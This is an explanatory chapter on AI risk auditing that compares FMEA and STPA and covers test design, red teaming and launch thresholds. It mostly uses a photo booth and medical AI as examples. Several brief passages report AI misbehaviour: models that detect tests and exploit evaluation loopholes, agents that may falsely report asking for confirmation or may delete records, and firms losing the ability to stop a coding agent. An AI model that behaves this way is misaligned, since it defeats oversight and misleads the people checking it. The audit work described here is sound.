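Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to the same system in their study of image generators, which is the source of the four types of failure in the previous section. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight industry experts. The artists came from six countries and already used image generators professionally. The experts had developed the generators, evaluated them or managed their release.

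The researchers then analysed three parts of the system's development and use, which they called scopes. The first was the preparation of training data, where they followed six filtering steps from the public documentation of Parti, an image generator. The second was a product that combined an image generator with two filters, one for the user's text and one for the finished pictures. The third was a filmmaker's use of that product to plan a video for a client.

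The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method for each scope, or roughly 60 to 72 hours in all. The researchers used FMEA and STPA without adapting them to social or ethical risks.

| Scope | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

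The equal totals are a coincidence and do not show that the methods work equally well. Failure modes and unsafe control actions are different units, and the researchers limited how much they analysed. In the filmmaker's case, for example, the FMEA covered three of seven steps, and the STPA covered three commands.

The content of the lists is more informative. Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications. With both methods, they found that a filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words. Marginalised groups often coin such words, so the generator might later fail to recognise words used by artists from those groups. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed elsewhere. They found it without access to the model, which is encouraging for auditors who must work with a supplier's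 system.

With STPA, they also found that the team responsible for ethical risks might deliver its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The delay could leave the training data with harmful content, poor-quality text-image pairs, or too little diversity. They also found that feedback was missing in the finished product. The product team adjusted the image generator without seeing the results from the filters the other team had designed.

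The late requirements are the study's best evidence for STPA, but an FMEA could also have caught them. The FMEA of data preparation started from the six filtering steps, which did not include delivering the requirements. If the researchers had listed delivery as a step, lateness would have been an obvious failure mode. STPA made the problem easier to find because it required the researchers to draw the teams and the instructions that passed between them.

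The researchers assumed how the teams divided the work, so the late requirements are a plausible hazard, not an observed one. They did both analyses themselves, without the artists and developers they had consulted. The lead author led both for every scope, so ideas could easily have carried over from one method to the other. Four members of the group had training or practical experience in the methods, but none had worked in safety engineering for ten years. They compared their findings with published research, which could confirm that others had noticed a problem. Nobody checked the lists against later failures, so the study cannot show which method would have prevented more harm.

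### What other comparisons found

Two comparisons outside AI tested the methods on software that controls vehicles and aircraft. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used a different method on each of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The methods were FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

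| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students produced about 36 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took about 23 percent longer, so they produced only about 10 percent more per hour. The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent, so either no two methods led to the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The column therefore shows each method's share of the combined output, not the share of real problems it found.

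Each method had only three trials, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. Still, they used FMEA to cover 60 percent of the requirement types in software systems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that FMEA does not suit software at all.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, found even less difference. It applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Such a system has many interacting components, so the comparison should have favoured STPA if Khlaaf's objection were decisive.

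Neither comparison covered how developers train a model, and ordinary STPA may be too coarse for that. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes a more detailed version, DeepSTPA, which adds commands from the development process and from functions inside the machine-learning system. Analysts found more hazards with DeepSTPA than with ordinary STPA, but it was more complicated and took longer. Although this comparison comes from the people who proposed DeepSTPA, it suggests that analysts using STPA find few hazards inside a part they have drawn as a single box.

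### Stating where the system will operate

Khlaaf's alternative to FMEA begins with the setting in which the system will work. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate properly. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow.

To apply the idea to other AI systems, Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings:

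- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including those whom the data describe
- the part of the system through which a problem arises, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data and money

Assessors use these headings to search for hazards and record what would trigger each one. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier learns from data that does not properly represent some groups. The trigger is its use on a patient who is not white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The assessors then combine severity and likelihood into a risk rating, propose fixes and rate the risk again.

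For the photo booth, the domain might be "indoor parties with adult guests, normal lighting and no staff". If the company also wants to rent the booth for discos, it must either test the booth under coloured lights or exclude such lighting from the domain. Stating the domain would also improve an FMEA, because the booth's failure rate depends on who the guests are, and the domain specifies which guests the occurrence score covers.

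General-purpose models have no single domain, since the same language model can summarise a contract, advise a patient and write software. Khlaaf therefore calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, noting that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no general assessment for every kind of vehicle.

However, the workload grows quickly. Her basic lists contain 17 applications, eight kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, which give 2,584 combinations before an assessor considers the other two headings. Choosing one application reduces this to 152, many of which would need only a moment's thought. But a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know which applications its customers have in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that use across many sectors makes comprehensive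 testing before release very difficult.

A developer could assess a model's most important intended uses and publish a list of them. A company with a different use in mind would then have to do its own assessment. It would know the setting well but usually could not inspect the training data, so it would need the developer's documents. This arrangement is workable, but it does not cover people who misuse the model, because they will not assess anything.

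### STPA and advanced AI

A general-purpose model's setting can be clearer when a company uses it internally. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They examined how the company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against FMEA because they judged it less suited to risks that arise from interactions.

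Their STPA included an oversight team, the software engineers and the agent, all of which could affect the company's code. One unsafe control action was a correct order to stop the agent that came only after the agent had done damage. This could happen if the oversight team recognised the danger but had to wait for an internal decision, or if the warning sat in a queue. They also identified the hazard that the safeguards might no longer match what the model can do.

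Another method, which looks at ordinary variation in how people work, showed that several safeguards could weaken together as staff grant exceptions, switch off alerts that never seem to find anything and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change can be reasonable, but all of them reduce the chance of catching a mistake.

These findings are hypotheses about how such a company could fail. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents, and they acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. They did not rank the hazards, because that would require data on incidents and workloads that only the developers have. They also did not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice. An internal auditor could rank the hazards and check whether the problems occur, which makes STPA more useful inside a company than outside it.

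Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, emphasise that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard. They provide prompts to help analysts find the causes of such hazards. So far, these cover a simple control system in operation and do not fully address systems with several AI agents or no single controller. The AI-FMEA in the previous section at least lists failures between agents, so STPA is not automatically the better choice for a complicated system.

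An auditor can also treat an AI company as a system of teams and examine how those teams develop a product. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to both the development and operation of machine-learning systems. They object that current analyses tend to examine the data or the model in isolation.

Some analysts now use AI to speed up STPA. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model propose loss scenarios, and they warn that such help can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and identifies several ways it could mislead its users. For example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could send out a report with unresolved errors. An auditor who uses such a tool should record its inputs and outputs and draw the control structure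 without it.

### Which method to use

The two methods need different information and have different blind spots.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts need | A list of functions or steps, and people who know each one well | A diagram of commands and feedback, and people who can see across teams |
| What they tend to find | Steps that fail, do too little or do too much | Late or missing commands, missing feedback, and harm from parts that work as designed |
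| What they tend to miss | Harm that builds up from several acceptable steps | Detailed faults within a step, such as wrong labels on training photographs |
| How they rank the results | By severity, occurrence and detection | The method includes no ranking |

An auditor can choose by asking whether someone could be harmed even if every person and component did what the plan required. If the answer is no, an FMEA is probably enough, as it would be for a photo booth with a manual button and a threshold that nobody can change after delivery. If the answer is yes, or if several teams or systems share control, the auditor should add an STPA. For example, if the company adjusts the booth's threshold remotely, the remote adjustment needs an STPA even if the rest of the booth does not.

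The child abuse screening tool needs both kinds of analysis. The agency decides how to use the scores, hotline workers can overrule them, and other officials decide whether to remove a child. Because the Allegheny model learned to predict those removals, a control diagram would show that the agency was checking the model's predictions against its own decisions. The auditors would still need an FMEA for ordinary faults, such as a missing record or a score attached to the wrong family.

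Rismani and colleagues recommend that auditors who use both methods start with STPA, because changing how teams and systems interact is often harder than changing a single step. In SMACTR, the auditors could use the stakeholder map and interviews to draw the control structure during mapping. They would then enter each loss scenario in the FMEA, so that they could rank it alongside the other failures and the testers could look for it. For the remotely controlled booth, they would add a row for the company's failure to learn when guests give up. A tester could check for this failure by raising the threshold on one booth and seeing whether anyone at the company noticed.

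## Testing the system against the failure list

In the testing stage, auditors try to cause the failures that the FMEA ranks highest. They should write down each test before running it, because a team that has already seen the results may choose a more lenient definition of failure.

### Turning a row into a test

A row of the FMEA gives the tester a failure and its suspected causes. The tester still has to choose the inputs, the groups to compare, the number of trials and the point at which a result counts as a failure. Here is an invented plan for the row on ignored smiles.

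| Part of the plan | Photo booth |
|---|---|
| Failure to provoke | A person smiles and the camera does not fire |
| Inputs | One smile from each person, in ordinary party lighting |
| Groups compared | Group A smiles broadly; group B smiles with the mouth closed |
| Number of trials | 400 people in each group |
| What counts as a failure | No picture within three seconds |

The time limit strongly affects the result. If people could keep trying for as long as they liked, most would eventually get a picture, and the company would learn little about guests who walk away after a few seconds. Someone also has to decide whether each person smiled, which two people could judge from a video that does not show whether the camera fired.

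The same row covers guests who don't smile, but they need a separate test because a smile detector that works properly will not respond to them. The tester checks whether the booth gives them another way to take a picture. If it has no manual button, a test with ten people is enough to demonstrate the problem.

The number of trials needed depends on how much the failure varies. To find out whether the booth keeps face images, a tester can switch on the diagnostic mode, stand in front of the camera without smiling, walk away and have someone inspect the disk. The software should behave the same way every time, so a few trials are enough. How often the booth fires by mistake varies from person to person, so that test needs hundreds of people who talk, yawn or chew in front of the camera.

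For the child abuse screening tool, a tester could write pairs of made-up family profiles that differ only in whether the parents have received public benefits. The tester would then count the pairs in which that change pushes the score over the threshold for an investigation. But families that receive benefits usually also have longer official records, so changing only one field may produce a profile of a family that could not exist.

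### Tailored inputs, pixel changes and accuracy tests

Raji and colleagues recommend testing the system with tailored inputs, chosen because testers expect them to trigger a listed failure. They distinguish these from pixel changes that no person would notice but that make a model misread an image. Both differ from the inputs in an ordinary accuracy test, which should resemble those the system will receive in use.

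| Test | Inputs | What the tester learns | Photo booth example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | A representative sample | How often the system works overall | 1,000 guests at ordinary parties |
| Tailored inputs | Cases likely to cause a listed failure | Whether the failure happens, and to whom | People who smile with their mouths closed |
| Pixel changes | Ordinary images with imperceptible alterations | Whether an attacker could fool the model | A grin that the detector reads as a neutral face |

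A good result in one of these tests is little evidence of a good result in the others. Engineers could make the detector resistant to pixel changes without making it any better at detecting closed-mouth smiles. Pixel changes are a low priority for the booth, because an attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the detector, and would only cause a missed photograph. They should be near the top of the list for a bank that unlocks accounts by face.

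Tailored inputs can also reveal that a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Liu and colleagues cite tests of a model that detected COVID-19 in chest x-rays. The markers that show left and right on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders could both mislead it. An accuracy test at a hospital that always places its markers the same way might never expose the model's reliance on them.

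Raji and colleagues want testers to consider combinations of traits as well, because the harms may not just add up. In a hypothetical example, a detector misses 15 percent of closed-mouth smiles and 5 percent of smiles from guests over 70, but half of the closed-mouth smiles from guests over 70. Two traits make four groups and three make eight, so testing three traits with 400 people per group takes 3,200 people. The severity ratings in the FMEA help the team decide which combinations are worth testing.

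### The photo booth's results

Suppose the testers carry out the plan and get the following results, which are also invented.

| Group | Missed smiles | Failure rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (broad smiles) | 12 of 400 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| B (closed-mouth smiles) | 60 of 400 | 15% | 11.8% to 18.8% |

A confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with the result. The intervals here use the Wilson formula, which is more reliable than the usual margin of error when a rate is close to zero. The difference between the groups is 12 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 16, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

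The rates differ from those in the earlier invented trial, where the excluded group included people who kept a straight face and guests had no time limit. Two teams can get very different numbers from the same booth if they define the groups or the failure differently, so the report should state the definitions beside the numbers.

If group B makes up a tenth of the customers, the average failure rate is

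0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2%

A manager who saw only the 4.2 percent figure might well accept it, even though the camera fails five times as often for one customer group as for the other. Adding up the test results would also be wrong, because the resulting miss rate of 9 percent (72 of 800 smiles) applies only to a party where half the guests smile with their mouths closed.

The testers recruited equal groups for a reason. If they had taken 800 customers at random, only about 80 would have belonged to group B, and the interval for that group would have run from about 9 to 24 percent. How many people they need depends on the difference they want to detect. For an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate number in each group is

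n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. About 85 people per group would be enough to distinguish 3 percent from 15 percent, but distinguishing 3 percent from 5 percent would take about 1,500. A test with 400 people per group that finds "no significant difference" could easily have missed a gap of two points.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 independent trials is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.75 percent, so a booth with no failures in the test could still fail about one guest in 133. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit on p is 3 divided by the number of trials. That is probably good enough for a missed picture. Ruling out a failure that endangers a child in more than 1 in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 trials without a failure,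 and few auditors could run that many.

### Why one try is not enough

Each person in the booth test smiled once, so the 15 percent miss rate could mean two things. The camera might miss any closed-mouth smile 15 percent of the time, so 48 percent of guests who pose for four pictures would miss at least one, but nearly all would get some. Or it might always miss the same 15 percent of people, which is much worse for them because they would get no pictures at all. The testers could find out which is true by having some of the group smile several times.

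In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how reliably language models answer easy questions. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the model's chance of getting all 16 tries right if it attempted each variant in a family four times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average chance of getting all 16 right was 86 percent.

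If each try had an independent 3 percent risk of failure, a model would have passed all 16 only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure was higher because the errors clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeated tries expose inconsistent answers, but a tester needs variants to find a wording that always fails. In most of the families where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four questions, so a tester who used a single wording would usually have missed the problem.

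Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates in everyday use. They also counted refusals as failures, which reduced Claude Opus 5.5's chance of getting all 16 right from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. That choice is reasonable for harmless questions about mugs, but a refusal would be the correct answer in a test of dangerous requests.

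### From a test result to a likelihood

The likelihoods that Raji and colleagues take from adversarial tests depend heavily on the tester and are not failure rates among customers. A skilled tester might find that the camera fails on closed-mouth smiles under red disco lights in 30 of 50 tries, or 60 percent. A less imaginative colleague who tests only under white light might report 15 percent for the same booth.

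Weighting each rate by how common the situation is reduces both problems. If closed-mouth smiles under red light make up 1 in 200 sessions, the 60 percent failure rate adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. The 4.2 percent average above likewise depends on the guess that group B is a tenth of customers. In the earlier invented trial, at most 6 percent of the guests could have belonged to group B, and that share would give an average of 3.7 percent.

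Deliberate attacks need a different calculation because attackers can try again. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries. A low success rate per try therefore offers little protection when repeating the attack takes little effort. Auditors should estimate how much effort an attack takes and how many people have a reason to attempt it.

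If the company has kept usage data from older booths, it could improve the estimate for ordinary customers by showing how many bookings are for discos and how many sessions end without a picture. A pilot provides better evidence, because someone can stand near the booth and ask people who walk away what happened. But a pilot with 1,000 guests would include only about 100 from group B, so the company would still need the test.

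After launch, the company can compare the booth's failure rate with the rate it measured beforehand. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline for hospitals, but warn that nobody routinely records the correct answer for each case once a system is in use. Hospitals must then rely on partial evidence, such as user feedback and registers of harmful incidents. The company would have the same difficulty with the booth, since guests who give up rarely write to the manufacturer. If it assumes that guests who don't complain had no problems, monitoring could make its original estimate less accurate.

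### The hip fracture audit

An audit of a hip fracture detector shows what these tests can find in a real system. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues examined a model that detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone. They had trained it on 45,786 hip x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. They then compared it with five radiologists on 400 x-rays of other emergency patients at the hospital, half of whom had a fracture.

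The model outperformed the radiologists on the main measure, the AUC, scoring 0.994 to their 0.969. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hip with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen hip without one. At its chosen threshold, the model caught 95.5 percent of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5 percent of the other hips. The lead author's thesis, Oakden-Rayner (2021), *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, gives confidence intervals of 91.8 to 97.9 percent and 97.0 to 100 percent for these rates. They correspond to nine missed fractures and one false alarm, which the article misprints as another missed fracture.

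The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists. They could answer that a fracture was likely but the patient needed another scan, and the researchers counted this answer as not finding a fracture. When the researchers counted such answers as finding one, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

The balanced mix of cases also made the alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Only 14 percent of the hospital's emergency hip x-rays showed a fracture. On a sample of 4,577 x-rays with that share of fractures, the model caught 94.5 percent of fractures and cleared 99.1 percent of other hips, nearly the same rates as in the balanced test. But because hips without fractures were more common, about 1 alarm in 18 would be false, compared with 1 in 192 in the balanced test.

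The researchers found a more serious problem when they tested the model on 81 x-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the same threshold the model detected only 30 of 40 fractures, or 75 percent. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 percent, but even the upper end is well below the Adelaide result. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the drop would make the model clinically unusable at Stanford.

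Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 restored the detection rate to 97.4 percent but caused false alarms for about 12 percent of the hips without a fracture. The team chose this threshold after seeing the results, so a hospital would have to confirm it on new patients. In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner admits that the team had no reasonable explanation for the shift.

The team adapted SMACTR and wrote an FMEA. According to Liu and colleagues, they scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 but left out detection, because hospital staff could not easily catch most of the failures and the scores would have been similar. They then compared the model's performance by sex, age, fracture location and how far the bone had moved, and found nothing unusual. The model did slightly worse for patients over 80, as did the radiologists.

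Comparisons between subgroups have exposed serious faults in other systems. Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model worked best on patients doctors had already diagnosed. But an auditor who makes many comparisons is also likely to find some differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level is 64 percent.

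In the hip audit, a radiologist identified the important group only after looking through all the model's errors and noticing that many involved abnormal bones or joints. The team went back through the 400 x-rays and found six such cases, each with either Paget's disease (a bone disorder) or a severe deformity at the top of the thigh bone. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50 percent, compared with 2.5 percent overall. Those three errors included the only false alarm.

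With only six cases, the confidence interval for the 50 percent figure runs from about 19 to 81 percent, and even that is too narrow because the team picked out the group after seeing the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that the finding may not be statistically reliable and say the purpose was to discover possible problems. This is a fair defence if someone then tests the group on a larger sample. Liu and colleagues report that the auditors recommended further monitoring of false alarms in patients with deformities and possibly excluding these patients from the intended use.

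The radiologist also found that the model had missed a fracture in which the bone was clearly out of place, an error few doctors would make. Yet the model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. AUC measures only how the model ranks cases, so a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold for an alarm.

The audit team had no data on race or ethnicity, so it could not compare those groups, and it excluded hips with metal implants, which made up 27 percent of the Adelaide images. The audit still found two serious problems in a model that had outperformed specialists, and neither came from the patient groups the auditors had defined in advance. Testers who work from a failure list should therefore also set aside time to try the system somewhere new and read its mistakes one by one.

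### Language models and agents

A vague FMEA entry is even harder to test for a language model, because almost any text could be an input. The entry on biased information in the impact assessment for GovGPT, New Zealand's public services chatbot, would give a tester no specific failure to provoke. A more useful row would be "a business owner who writes in Māori gets a wrong answer about a benefit". The tester could ask the chatbot the same 100 questions in English and Māori, in several wordings and several times each, and count the answers that contradict the official rules.

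Someone then has to mark thousands of answers. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to do this and had a second model check the answers marked wrong. The second model classed about 3 percent of these as potentially correct or defensible. This check could not catch wrong answers that the first model had accepted, so an auditor who uses the same method should also have people read a sample of the accepted answers.

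Auditors need to test what agents do as well as what they write. The invented tests below show how they could check for three of the failure modes in AI-FMEA, the version of the method for agents.

| Failure mode | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The agent gets an unclear request to tidy a copy of a customer database | It deletes records without asking for confirmation |
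| Outdated memory | The agent's memory holds an old repair procedure, and the current one is in the manual | It recommends the old procedure |
| Information loss between agents | A report with one critical warning passes through three agents | The warning is missing from the final summary |

The tester should take the result from the database or the system's logs, since an agent may report that it asked for confirmation when it did not. Running each test with and without a control, such as a required confirmation step, shows whether the control works.

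The test environment should look as much like the real one as safety allows. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before launch. This undermines the calculation for zero failures, which assumes the system behaves the same in both settings. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, 30,000 clean trials could be very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

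### The dispute over red teaming

Companies usually call such tests red teaming, and critics object that the term covers too much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) is subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" The dispute matters to auditors because two companies can both report that they red-teamed a model when one tested it for an afternoon and the other for months.

Khlaaf argues that most red teaming of language models is misnamed because, unlike red teaming in cybersecurity, it does not test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a realistic attack. She would call it boundary testing or stress testing, and warns that the borrowed term can give people a false sense of safety.

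She is right about the difference, and an internal auditor can run both kinds of test. Looking for smiles that the booth misses is a stress test. Raising the threshold on one booth to see whether anyone at the company notices is closer to red teaming in the security sense, because it tests the people as well as the product. If a report called both "red teaming", managers could believe that staff would notice a problem when nobody had tested whether they would.

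How much adversarial testing is enough remains unsettled. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, acknowledge that AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Citing Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), they describe it as using cybersecurity techniques to search for weaknesses unique to AI systems. They say its main aim is coverage, meaning a view of all the harms a system could cause. But nobody has a complete list of those harms, so a team cannot calculate what share it has covered.

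Kennedy and colleagues tried to add structure through public exercises with fixed scenarios. In a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled to test three language models. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. High scorers from the pilot then tested four developers' products in person, using six risk categories from an existing framework, and assessed how useful the framework was. A third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

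The fixed scenarios answer part of the criticism, because everyone knows in advance what the testers are looking for. Public recruitment helps with two weaknesses of in-house teams, which may lack diversity and tend to favour the developer's own categories of harm. However, participants in the pilot were trying to produce as many violations as possible, so the count depends on how many people took part and how long they kept trying. The paper reports neither failure rates nor a comparison with an in-house team, so it does not show that public exercises find more failures.

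Kennedy and colleagues also note the complaint that general lists of harms are hard to apply to a particular product. A combined audit has an advantage here because the FMEA already lists the failures that matter for the system being audited. The auditors can then record every attempt to provoke these failures, including unsuccessful ones, along with the system version, the time spent and the rule for counting a failure. Testers of the next version can use these records to repeat the attempts and check whether the failure rate has changed.

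## Rating the remaining risk and deciding on launch

In the reflection stage, auditors use the test results to recommend that the company launch the system, delay it or cancel it. They start by correcting the FMEA, because its occurrence scores were only estimates before the tests.

### Revising the photo booth's scores

The booth's team had guessed that the camera would ignore about 3 percent of guests, which gave an occurrence score of 5. In the invented test, the camera missed 15 percent of group B's closed-mouth smiles. That rate scores 8 on the booth's scale, so the RPN for ignored smiles rises from 210 to 6 × 8 × 7 = 336. A team that used the 4.2 percent average for all customers would leave the score at 5 and conclude that the test had confirmed its guess.

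The next change is harder to defend. Because the company now has a test that catches the failure, the team lowers the detection score from 7 to 3. This reduces the RPN to 144, although the booth still ignores 15 percent of group B. The lower score makes sense if the company will hold back any version that fails the test. If it launches the booth anyway, customers are no better off, and guests who give up are as hard to find in the booth's records as before.

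Suppose the developers then retrain the detector and add a manual button. In a new test with different people, the camera misses 20 of 400 closed-mouth smiles. Severity falls to 3 because a guest can press the button instead.

| Stage (invented scores) | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Risk chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 | Not yet rated |
| After the test | 6 | 8 | 7 | 336 | High |
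| Test counted as a control | 6 | 8 | 3 | 144 | High |
| After retraining and the button | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 | Low |

The last occurrence score is borderline. Twenty misses in 400 is exactly 5 percent, the top of the band for a 5, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 7.6 percent. A cautious auditor could therefore choose a 6, which would give an RPN of 54. The testers also need to repeat the test with group A, since retraining a model for one group can make it worse for another. Suppose the camera again misses 12 of 400.

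### The ethical risk analysis chart

Raji and colleagues leave detection out of their risk chart, so counting the test as a control does not change the rating. Khlaaf's risk index also uses only probability and severity. But Raji and colleagues give no rule for combining the two, and they call the combined rating a "severity indication", which a reader could easily confuse with the severity of the harm. A company that uses the chart should write down its own rule before testing. For example, the booth's auditors might rate a risk high if its severity score is at least 4 and it affects more than 10 percent of any group's sessions.

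That rule would be too lenient for the risk from stored face images, which is rare but has a severity of 9. The auditors need a second rule that no risk with a severity of 9 or 10 can be rated low. They should also list the failures that the company would not notice after launch. Ease of detection is a poor reason to call a risk small, but it helps the company decide what to monitor.

### The mitigation plan

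The mitigation plan can follow the FMEA worksheet in PMI's *Use FMEAs to improve your product development process*, where the team recommends actions, assigns responsibility for them and records the results to get a new RPN. The plan below for the booth is invented and uses job titles where a real plan would name people.

| Risk | Action and owner | Deadline | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
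| Booth keeps face images | Software engineer removes the diagnostic mode | This week | Nobody finds images on the disk after an abandoned session |
| Camera ignores closed-mouth smiles | Lead developer retrains the detector | Before launch | New test with 400 people in each group |
| Guests with neutral expressions get no picture | Designer adds a manual button | Before launch | Ten people with straight faces all get pictures |
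| Company never hears from guests who give up | Operations manager adds a counter for abandoned sessions | Before the first rental | A tester walks away and the count rises |

The last column matters most because an engineer can finish retraining without fixing the detector. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot find more photographs of closed-mouth smiles give the existing examples more weight in training or produce simulated ones.

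Liu and colleagues also warn against repairs that exclude the people a system serves badly. A hospital that sends such patients elsewhere could end up accepting worse care for them. The manual button creates a mild version of this problem if most guests get their pictures automatically and a few have to press it. Raji and colleagues suggest leaving the smile trigger off by default, which would help because everyone would then start with the button.

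### How close to equal is close enough

The repaired booth misses 3 percent of group A's smiles and 5 percent of group B's. Raji and colleagues don't specify how small such a gap must be, and the answer depends partly on how the company measures it. If the company requires every group's success rate to be at least 80 percent of the best group's, even the original booth would pass, because its 85 percent success rate for group B is 88 percent of group A's 97 percent. If the company instead allows no group to fail more than 1.25 times as often as another, the repaired booth breaks the rule, because it fails group B 1.67 times as often as group A.

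A limit on the gap alone has another flaw. The company could meet that limit by making the booth worse for group A, so it should also limit each group's failure rate.

The RPN is no substitute for these limits. If the company accepted any RPN below 150, the booth could pass at 144 without a repair. Accendo Reliability's *Prioritizing risk for corrective actions in an FMEA* warns that such thresholds can lead teams under pressure to bias their scores. AIAG (2008), the American car industry group, advises against RPN thresholds in its FMEA manual. Liu and colleagues use the RPN to rank risks and as a baseline for the next audit, but say it is not a measure of safety.

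### Fixed limits

A fixed limit on the failure rate at least refers to something that happens to customers, and a company can set it before testing. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. The risk that remains, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no numbers, so developers still have to choose them.

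They also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. For dangerous capabilities, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let developers compare either the average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit. If the booth's limit were "no more than 5 percent", group B would just pass on the average but fail on the upper end, at 7.6 percent. Group A would also fail on the upper end, at 5.2 percent, although the camera missed only 3 percent of its smiles. Using the upper end gives the company a reason to test more people, because a larger sample narrows the interval.

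*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models mostly use a different kind of limit, the capability threshold, which triggers safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Such a threshold does not specify how much risk may remain after the safeguards are added.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law instead requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a phrase whose legal meaning comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine operator. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. Spending £1 million to save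 five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not, and there is no formula for the cases in between.

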